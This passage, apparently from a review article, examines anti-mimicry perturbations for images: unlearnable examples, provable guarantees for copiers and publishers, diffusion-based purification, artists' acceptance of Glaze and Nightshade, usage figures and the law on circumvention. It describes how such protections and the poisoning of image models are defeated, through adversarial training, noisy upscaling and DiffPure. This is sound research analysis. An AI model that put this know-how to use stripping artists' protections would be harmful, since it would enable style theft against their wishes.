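Most of the mathematical work on perturbed training data concerns classifiers. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) aimed to alter photographs so that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Their method makes the training error smaller, the opposite of what AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth do.

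A network learns by correcting its errors. If the error on a picture is already close to zero, the training program has almost nothing to correct, and the picture has little influence on the network. Huang and colleagues therefore look for error-minimising noise, which solves

min_θ average over i of [ min_{δ_i} L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) ], with ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ η

Here x_i is a picture, y_i its label, δ_i its perturbation, f_θ a source network used for the computation, and L the classification error. Both minimisations lower the same error. The inner one adjusts the pictures, and the outer one trains the network. The program alternates between them:

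1. It trains the source network for a small number of steps on the perturbed pictures.
2. It adjusts each perturbation by projected gradient descent to lower the error.
3. It repeats both steps until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed pictures.

The program has to limit the training in the first step. Otherwise, the network would presumably reach a low error by learning what the pictures show, and there would be little error left for the noise to reduce.

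Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. A standard network trained on the clean pictures classified 94.8% of new pictures correctly. When trained on the perturbed pictures, it classified 19.9% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers also tried adding the same noise to every picture in a category, which lowered accuracy to 16.4% but is easier to spot.

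The network in such an experiment learns a shortcut, since recognising the noise is easier than recognising a horse. Liu, Chen and Zhang showed how simple the shortcut can be by computing perturbations with only a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum of the colour values. The computation took less than a minute on a graphics processor, compared with over 15 hours for one earlier method, and the perturbations still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 12.8%.

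But shortcuts are easy to disrupt. A copier could try converting the training pictures to greyscale without knowing anything about unlearnable examples. In the same study, this raised accuracy on Huang and colleagues' perturbed pictures from 24.8% to 89.2%, about the same as for clean greyscale pictures.

The protection also depends on perturbing nearly all the training pictures. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy rose from 20.5% to 92.5% when they added an equal number of clean pictures to the perturbed ones. The noise doesn't help classify the clean half, so the network has to learn the pictures' content. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, so the perturbed pictures, if anything, helped slightly.

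Someone who copies the images may also want to train a model other than a classifier. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) found that models still learned well from unlearnable examples when the task was semantic segmentation, which means marking which parts of a picture belong to each kind of object.

### A theorem for the copier

Tao and colleagues proved that a copier who trains a classifier can limit the damage from any perturbation of known size. The copier uses adversarial training, with the worst alteration of each picture that the program can find within some radius ρ. The theorem says that, for any classifier f,

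error of f on the clean data ≤ worst-case error of f within ρ of the perturbed data

as long as ρ is at least as large as the publisher's budget η. Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, and so pushes down a limit on the left-hand side.

This holds because the publisher changed each picture by at most η, so the clean original lies within η of the perturbed version. If the classifier labels every picture within that distance correctly, it also labels the original correctly. The copier doesn't need to know which of those pictures is the original or how the publisher computed the perturbation.

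The theorem needs several conditions:

- The labels must be correct. Nightshade meets this condition, but a mislabelled picture does not.
- Pictures within the radius must share the same label, so the radius can't be so large that it turns a cat into a dog.
- The copier must choose ρ well. If ρ is smaller than η, the limit no longer holds. If ρ is much larger, it holds but may be too high to be useful.
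- The worst-case error must actually become small. The theorem doesn't promise this, and adversarial training usually costs a classifier some accuracy on clean pictures.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirmed that adversarial training breaks error-minimising noise, and proposed a stronger version. This version minimises the error after an inner step searches for the worst alteration, which turns min-min into min-min-max. Even an adversarially trained network then learns little. The theorem still holds. If a network's worst-case error is low within a radius that covers the whole budget, its error on the originals must be low too. The stronger noise can therefore succeed only if the copier's radius is too small, or if the network's worst-case error is low on the training pictures but not on new ones from the same source.

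None of this carries over usefully to a diffusion model. An inequality of the same form holds for the denoiser's training loss, because the clean picture is still within η of the perturbed one. But a classifier can label every picture within the radius correctly because they all have the same label. A generator learns which pictures are likely, so a low loss on every picture within the radius would mean treating all of them as likely, including the perturbed one. Such a model could generate the unwanted pattern as readily as clean brushwork.

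Lee and colleagues avoided this difficulty with their robust encoder because they trained it on clean pictures and computed the perturbations themselves. They could therefore use the clean original as the correct answer for each altered picture. Someone who has only an artist's protected pictures doesn't have those originals.

### Certificates for the publisher

Other researchers have looked for guarantees in the publisher's favour. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, define the true learnability of a perturbed collection as the highest accuracy on clean pictures that any learning algorithm can reach by training on it. This is the maximum over G again, for classifiers, and they call it intractable. They therefore calculate a limit for a smaller set of classifiers:

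1. They train a surrogate classifier on the perturbed pictures.
2. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to all of its weights, many times over, and measure the accuracy of each resulting classifier on clean pictures.
3. They choose a confidence level q and a distance r, and calculate q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. They find the accuracy that a share q̄ of the sampled classifiers does not exceed, with a margin for sampling error.

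The theorem extends this accuracy limit to nearby classifiers. If the centre of the noise moves by up to r in any direction, at least a share q of the classifiers drawn around the new centre stay within the limit. For example, with q = 0.9 and r = σ, q̄ is about 0.989. The publisher finds the accuracy that 98.9% of the samples do not exceed, and can then conclude that at least 90% of the classifiers drawn around any centre within r do not exceed it either.

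This certificate holds however the copier trained the classifier, as long as the classifier's weights end up inside the certified region. But a copier who starts from different random weights will normally end up far outside that region, and one who uses a different architecture has weights that can't be compared with the surrogate's. Wang, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate covers only some copiers and report their other results as ordinary tests.

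They also show why such a limit is useful. They took a classifier trained on Huang and colleagues' kind of noise and trained it a little further on clean pictures amounting to 5 to 10% of the original collection. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80% with very little change to the weights, so the network that seemed to have learned nothing was already very close to one that worked.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead try to raise the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier has because some pictures could belong to more than one category. Their program estimates this error by comparing each picture with its neighbours, then alters the pictures within the perturbation budget to raise the estimate. They prove that the estimate can't fall if the steps are small enough. In the experiment with half clean and half perturbed pictures, their method reduced accuracy to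 69.7%, compared with 92.5% for the older method.

That is an improvement for a publisher who can protect only some pictures, but "provably" applies to the estimated Bayes error, not the true one. The true Bayes error is a lower limit on the error of every classifier, including a person. If people still recognise the perturbed horse as a horse, the true Bayes error must be low, however high the estimate is. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of pictures grows, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of colour values in each picture, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

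Work from 2026 has not closed these gaps. *UTOPIA* (2026) proves an upper limit on accuracy, but only for tabular data and a linear classifier with random noise in its weights. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on preventing models from learning data and on making them forget it. They warn that certificates of the kind just described "may be loose", meaning that a copier may reach a much higher accuracy than the certified one. They also found no formal guarantee that a model trained on protected data retains nothing from it. Two of them, Derui Wang and Minhui Xue, developed the 2024 certificate. *SoK* also proves new guarantees, but only for models that have been through a certified forgetting procedure, which a copier has no reason to run.

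All of these certificates limit a classifier's accuracy. An equivalent for style mimicry would need a mathematical measure of how well a picture imitates an artist, and researchers still rely on human judges for that.

### What added noise does to a perturbation

For cleaning, the best-known theorem comes from the paper that introduced DiffPure. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compare two distributions, one of clean pictures and one of perturbed pictures. Let p_t and q_t be these distributions after the program has added noise up to time t. The theorem says

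∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily someone can tell apart samples from two distributions, and is zero if the distributions are identical. The theorem therefore means that clean and perturbed pictures become harder to distinguish as noise increases. Nie and colleagues describe the perturbations as "washed out".

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly this happens. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives the rate as half the squared noise strength times the Fisher divergence, another measure of the difference between the distributions. But nobody knows the Fisher divergence for real pictures. The theorem also holds for any two distributions, so noise makes photographs of cats and photographs of dogs harder to tell apart in the same way. *LoRID* (2024) proves a version for the separate steps that real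 programs use.

A simpler case shows the size of the effect. Take one picture X and its protected version X + δ, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to both. The results follow two normal distributions with the same spread and different centres. For these, a standard formula, which *CLIPure* (2025) also uses, gives

D_KL = ‖δ‖² / 2σ²

In Park and colleagues' tests, PhotoGuard's perturbations on faces had a PSNR of 34.6 decibels. With colour values from 0 to 1, this means an average squared change of 0.000347 per value. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture has 786,432 values, so ‖δ‖² is about 273.

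Noise with σ = 0.1 is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 255, roughly five times the typical change made by the perturbation, and makes a picture visibly grainy. Each colour value then contributes only about 0.017 nats to the divergence, but the picture's 786,432 values together contribute about 13,600. (A nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Someone who had both pictures could therefore tell which one was under the noise practically every time.

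To lower the divergence to 0.5, σ would have to be about 16.5, more than sixteen times the full range from black to white, which would leave nothing recognisable in the image. Even then, the same person could pick the right picture 69% of the time.

Moderate noise therefore doesn't destroy the information about the perturbation. But the calculation assumes an observer who knows both pictures exactly, and a copier's model works without exact information about either. The divergence between the theorem's two whole distributions can be much smaller than the average divergence between such pairs, because a grainy patch could be a trace of the perturbation or the texture of some other picture. So an ideal observer could use 13,600 nats, but a real network may use hardly any of that. This would explain why random noise alone restored most of the likeness in some of the fine-tuning tests described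 earlier.

The restoring model probably removes what remains of the tool's pattern rather than redrawing it. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them, and a model that redraws the original and protected pictures as the same clean face reduces it to zero. Whether a particular model does so depends on what it learned, which the theorem doesn't cover.

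Nie and colleagues have a second theorem, which concerns the finished picture. With high probability, the distance between the cleaned picture and the clean original is at most

‖δ‖ + σ·C + γ·C_s

where σ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, γ grows with the noise, and C and C_s are constants. This limit is lowest without any noise, when it equals ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation itself. It therefore can't prove that cleaning removes anything. For the picture in the example, ‖δ‖ is 16.5 and C is about 1,250, so the limit at σ = 0.1 is above 140. A cleaned picture could be more than eight times as far from the original as the protected one and still satisfy the theorem. The result is useful as a warning that too much noise damages the picture.

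*ADBM* (2024) notes that DiffPure lacks a strong guarantee and offers one for its own cleaner, which would remove perturbations perfectly if its training loss fell to zero. In practice, the loss doesn't reach zero, because noise destroys some detail that no model can recover exactly.

A publisher can also try to make a pattern that the restoring model keeps, which neither of Nie and colleagues' theorems rules out. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) perturbs the latent instead of the pixels, and reports that fine-tuning on the pictures failed until DiffPure ran for more than 150 steps. But the copier acts after the publisher and can choose the number of steps, as long as enough of the picture is left to copy.

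## Perception studies, surveys and evidence from real use

A protection that may fail within a few years can still be worth using if its drawbacks for the publisher are small. These drawbacks include visible changes to the picture, hours of waiting and possibly a false sense of safety.

### How much change artists accept

Shan and colleagues asked the 1,156 artists in their 2023 survey how much visible change they would accept. Each artist saw three randomly chosen pairs of pictures, each an original and its Glaze-protected version, and said whether they would post the protected version on their own website instead of the original. The table compares their answers with how well the protection worked. The limit p is Glaze's cap on the LPIPS distance between the two versions.

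| Limit p | Artists willing to post | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.2 | 32.8% | 96.1% |

Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 improved protection by less than three percentage points but put off well over half of the artists. This is a good reason to use a low setting, at least against a copier who uses the pictures as they are.

The 92% figure measures how many artists were willing to post the pictures, not how many saw no difference. Shan and colleagues describe the changes at 0.2 as clearly visible, yet almost a third of the artists would have posted those pictures. Some said they would accept a lot of damage because having their style stolen would be worse. More than 80% had already posted pictures with watermarks or at reduced resolution.

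Because the pairs were random, nearly all the artists were also judging somebody else's work, and people may be less tolerant of changes to their own. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, helped to test Glaze and Nightshade before their release and still uses both. She calls the changes a "necessary sacrifice" in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. On the magazine's podcast, *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence*, the reporter who interviewed her said the changes are often noticeable, at least to Zakuga.

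### Flat colours and smooth areas

The Glaze team says that its changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

The Glaze team has tried several times to fix this. Thacker (2023) reported that Glaze 1.0 moved the changes to areas where they are less noticeable, and that it should work better on large areas of flat colour. The team says version 2.0 made further "great strides". But Hönig and colleagues compared versions 1.1.1 and 2.0 on work by nulevoy, who draws in a cartoon style, and found the newer perturbations more visible and spread evenly across the picture.

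They looked at only one artist and used the highest setting, so the default setting may well have improved. The announcement of version 2.0 also promised better robustness for smooth art such as anime and cartoons. The developers may have achieved this partly by strengthening the perturbation in smooth areas. If so, it didn't help nulevoy, because noisy upscaling worked as well against version 2.0 as against the older version.

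In its reply to that study, the Glaze team reports that noisy upscaling works best on smooth pictures with clear colours. On textured art, the upscaler destroys more of the style while removing the perturbation. Cartoonists therefore get the most visible changes and the protection that is easiest to remove.

### Placing the changes where people notice them least

Restricting a perturbation to a small part of the picture can make it less noticeable, but it also weakens the protection. In *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the face or the centre of each painting. FID, which is higher when the imitations differ more from real paintings, was 260.2 with partial protection and 299.1 with full protection. The copier's model could still learn the style from the untouched areas.

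Their own method, IMPASTO, therefore perturbs the whole picture, but unevenly. The program first calculates a map M with one value per pixel. The value is close to 1 where people easily notice a small change and close to 0 where they hardly notice one. It then adds this penalty to the objective of an existing tool:

(Σ |M_i · δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

Here δ_i is the change at pixel i, and the exponent p is unrelated to Glaze's limit. Suppose M is 0.9 in a clear sky and 0.1 in dense brushwork. A change of ten colour steps then counts as nine in the sky and one in the brushwork, which favours putting most of the perturbation in the brushwork.

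The maps come from research on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change the human eye can detect. Ahn and colleagues compared five of these maps. DISTS, like LPIPS, automatically measures how much two images differ, and a lower value means a less visible perturbation.

| Map based on | DISTS | FID of the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| Brightness | 0.175 | 284.7 |
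| Local contrast | 0.169 | 280.8 |
| Sensitivity to fine and coarse detail | 0.172 | 273.2 |
| Variation within small patches | 0.171 | 277.7 |
| Entropy of small patches | 0.174 | 277.3 |

Every map made the perturbation less visible but also weakened the protection. The contrast map lowered DISTS by 20% and FID by 6%. The 6% drop in FID can mean a loss of protection greater than 6%, because imitations of unprotected paintings also have an FID well above zero.

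The full method mixes the five maps in proportions fitted to each picture, because the best map for one painting may work poorly for another. It estimates how difficult the picture is to protect by running the original and the protected version through a diffusion model and measuring how much the results differ, then adjusts the strength accordingly. It also limits the change in several other measures of appearance. Ahn and colleagues report that IMPASTO substantially improves the look of protected pictures without reducing protection.

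Flat art remains a problem for any method of this kind. In a drawing with even colours and clean lines, M is high almost everywhere, so the program has few places to hide the perturbation. It can either weaken the whole perturbation or leave it visible.

### Does stronger protection have to be more visible?

Park and colleagues measured how visible the perturbations were for all ten methods in their 2026 comparison, each with a budget of 12/255. The table also includes the weakened version of PDM. A higher LPIPS means a more visible change.

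| Method | LPIPS, faces | LPIPS, artworks |
|---|---|---|
| SDS | 0.174 | 0.094 |
| PDM, weakened | 0.191 | 0.123 |
| ACE | 0.198 | 0.107 |
| AdvDM | 0.219 | 0.137 |
| RID | 0.219 | 0.164 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.221 | 0.144 |
| CAAT | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Mist | 0.224 | 0.114 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.226 | 0.115 |
| MetaCloak | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| PDM | 0.244 | 0.164 |

More visible methods do not reliably protect better. Among the nine older methods, PhotoGuard and Mist protected artworks best, yet only SDS and ACE were less visible. MetaCloak was the most visible of all on artworks but protected them less well than PhotoGuard or Mist.

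Within a single method, stronger protection is more visible. Weakening PDM lowered its LPIPS on artworks from 0.164 to 0.123, but the copier's model then got closer to the artist's style, with the similarity score rising from 0.156 to 0.207. Park and colleagues also varied the budget for the TRP loss on faces. The likeness score fell from 0.406 without protection to 0.338 at 4/255, 0.134 at 8/255 and 0.035 at 16/255. A developer can find a method that is both stronger and less visible, but an artist who has already chosen a tool has to accept either weaker protection or more visible changes.

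Every LPIPS score for artworks in the table is above 0.05, the limit at which 92% of surveyed artists were willing to post perturbed work. PDM's 0.164 is closer to 0.2, where only a third were willing. This suggests that many artists would not accept PDM, but it can't predict how many, because versions of LPIPS use somewhat different scales and two perturbations with the same score can look quite different.

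### Downloads and users

Artists began to use the tools quickly. Shan and colleagues counted more than 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, three months after its release. VentureBeat reported 2.2 million in January 2024, when Nightshade came out. According to The Week's *Nightshade*, people downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in its first five days.

In June 2025, TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* put the total for both tools at more than 8.8 million. The LightShed project page credits this figure to an April 2025 *Forbes* article, so it is about a year and a half old.

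Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Shan and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of independent artists, far fewer than the 8.8 million downloads. Many people must have downloaded the tools more than once, for example to get a new version or to install both programs, or else many of them weren't independent artists. The total also doesn't measure how many pictures people protected, since one person may try Glaze once and another may use it on every new picture for years.

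Little is known about the users. Artnet News reported that the Nightshade team didn't record where downloads came from, although reactions on social media suggested that people were using it worldwide. The Glaze website has a Japanese translation, and the developers have explained an error caused by Japanese file names, so at least some users are in Japan.

### Waiting time and hardware

The Glaze team first had desktop computers in mind, but learned after the release that many artists worked on older machines without a suitable graphics card, or on tablets and phones.

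Nightshade needs an Nvidia graphics card with more than 4 gigabytes of memory to run at full speed on Windows, and some common older cards don't work. According to the Nightshade team's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, a picture that should take 20 minutes on an ordinary processor can take five hours if other large programs are using memory. At that speed, 20 pictures would take more than four days. Zakuga also reports waiting hours for a single picture. Nightshade gained support for the graphics hardware in newer Macs in April 2024.

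The Nightshade team's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists whose style might be copied not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. It recommends running Nightshade first and then Glaze, which means waiting for both programs, and notes that the two interfere with each other slightly. Tests with LightShed indicated that using both may also make a picture easier to detect.

The team opened WebGlaze in August 2023 for people whose computers can't run the desktop program. An artist uploads a picture through a browser, and a server at the University of Chicago protects it and emails back the result. The service is free, but it requires an invitation, excludes people who use generative AI, and limits the number of pictures per day and per week. The team says it deletes both the original and the protected picture immediately afterwards. A publisher has to trust this promise, whereas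 the desktop program never sends the picture anywhere.

WebGlaze also exposed a flaw in how Glaze checked whether a perturbation was strong enough. Early versions used a CLIP score, but in autumn 2023 the team realised that it measured only how much of the new style appeared in imitations, not how much of the artist's own style remained. Some pictures had therefore passed the check even though an imitator could still reproduce the artist's style. The team replaced the check with recommended strengths for broad categories of style, based on test imitations that they also judged by eye. Artists who had relied on the earlier check could not have noticed the problem themselves.

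### Why artists continue

The developers have never promised lasting protection. The Glaze team calls the tool "not a permanent solution", and Shawn Shan, its lead developer, said in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* that such tools are "far from future-proof". He compared them to firewalls, which most people use even though they can be bypassed. Jinghui Chen of Pennsylvania State University, who co-wrote a study on the effectiveness of tools like Glaze, expects them to weaken as AI gets stronger but regards them as a first step.

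MediaNama (2024) quotes Nightshade's developers as saying they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until buying a licence becomes a reasonable alternative. Ben Zhao, who leads the group, told a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade should give copyright "a little bit of teeth".

Removing work from the internet or posting less of it is an unattractive alternative for artists, since an illustrator who lives on commissions needs potential clients to see the work. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 95% of artists posted work online. Of these, 53% had removed some of it or expected to post less because of AI imitation, and 55% of that group thought that doing so would significantly harm their careers.

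Asking companies not to collect the pictures isn't easy either. A website can include a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites. Most used hosting services that don't let the artist change the file, and fewer than 17% of the artists who could change it had blocked AI crawlers. A perturbation stays with the picture wherever someone posts it, and an artist can add one without controlling the website.

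The Glaze team took Hönig and colleagues' warning about false confidence to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and disagreed. It compares Glaze to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful although they sometimes fail, and expects artists to protect their pictures again whenever a better version of Glaze comes out. It argues that the critics underestimate how much effort artists are willing to make.

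The comparison with antivirus programs is imperfect because an updated antivirus program protects the whole computer from then on, while re-protecting a portfolio helps only against people who download it afterwards.

Whether imperfect protection does more harm than good depends on what the artist would have done without it. An artist who would have posted the picture anyway loses only time and some image quality by protecting it, while one who would have kept it offline takes a new risk. Both groups are probably large, since about half of all the artists surveyed had cut back their online work or expected to. Artists in the second group may still be right to post if the commissions are worth the risk of imitation to them, but they need an accurate idea of that risk to decide.

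The Glaze team could explain this more clearly. Its introduction to Glaze lists compression, resizing and added noise among the things that don't break the protection, but further down the same page the team acknowledges that noisy upscaling had "significant results" against version 1.1. Artists who read only the first part could easily think their pictures are safer than they are. When TU Darmstadt announced LightShed, it likewise said that people may have overestimated how well the tools protect.

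Zakuga doesn't seem to be under this illusion. She intends to keep using Glaze and Nightshade for as long as she can, and calls them "the best solution we have now". The developers still maintain Glaze. Their *Glaze and Nightshade* page offers version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards, but the announcement doesn't mention any new resistance to cleaning.

### Copiers and companies outside the laboratory

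Shan and colleagues describe several attempts to defeat Glaze in the first three months after its release. One used PEZ, a method that searches for a prompt that reproduces a single picture. Another smoothed the pixels repeatedly to remove the perturbation. The developers tested both and found that Glaze still worked, though they illustrate this mainly with examples.

It is much harder to find out whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. The experiments described earlier show that poisoned pictures can corrupt models that researchers train themselves, but they can't show how many of these pictures a company collected or what happened when it trained on them.

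The quality of released image generators is only weak evidence that Nightshade fails, and no evidence that it works. If Nightshade damaged a company's training run, the developers would probably notice the poor pictures before release, return to an earlier saved version and have little reason to tell anyone. The public would then see a new model that works, just as it would if the poison had no effect or never reached the training set. Better evidence would have to come from inside a company, such as training records or an engineer's account, or from an outside audit of its data.

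Deterrence is just as difficult to observe. A company may decide to license pictures because of Nightshade, a lawsuit or the wish for better captions. Scientific American says only that Nightshade could "theoretically" encourage companies to pay for pictures. Download figures count the people who hope to deter companies, so they don't show whether any company was deterred.

The *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label poisoned pictures as "Nightshaded", because model trainers would then find and remove them. This is the developers' expectation and doesn't establish what any company does. A company with a detector like LightShed wouldn't need the label to find them.

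In March 2025, OpenAI added an image feature to ChatGPT, and users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. This doesn't show that the protection tools failed. Glaze is meant to stop someone from teaching a model a new style through fine-tuning, and its developers say it does little or nothing for styles the base model already knows. OpenAI later announced that it would block some prompts asking for the styles of living artists, which restricts what users can request but doesn't address which pictures the company trains on.

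### Whether removing a perturbation is lawful

Copyright law protects particular works and generally doesn't protect a style, as TU Darmstadt noted in connection with the Ghibli pictures. An artist may therefore have no claim against someone for merely imitating their style. But many countries also forbid breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and an artist might argue that a perturbation is such a lock.

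In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a measure, such as a password or encryption, that "effectively controls access" to a work. A perturbation fits this description badly because anyone can still view and save the protected picture in a browser. A separate rule prohibits distributing tools for getting around measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. A program made specifically to remove Glaze comes closer to violating that rule than a general image editor, which has many other uses. But the perturbation would still have to count as a measure that effectively protects such a right, and it leaves the file as easy to copy as before.

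The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 has a broader definition. It covers technology designed to prevent or restrict uses that the rightholder hasn't authorised, which seems to fit a protective perturbation better. But the measure must also be "effective", which the directive links to whether it achieves its protective purpose. A copier could cite the tests with noisy upscaling to argue that Glaze doesn't achieve its purpose. The artist could reply that a measure doesn't have to be unbreakable to be effective, since otherwise the law would never apply to anyone who had broken one.
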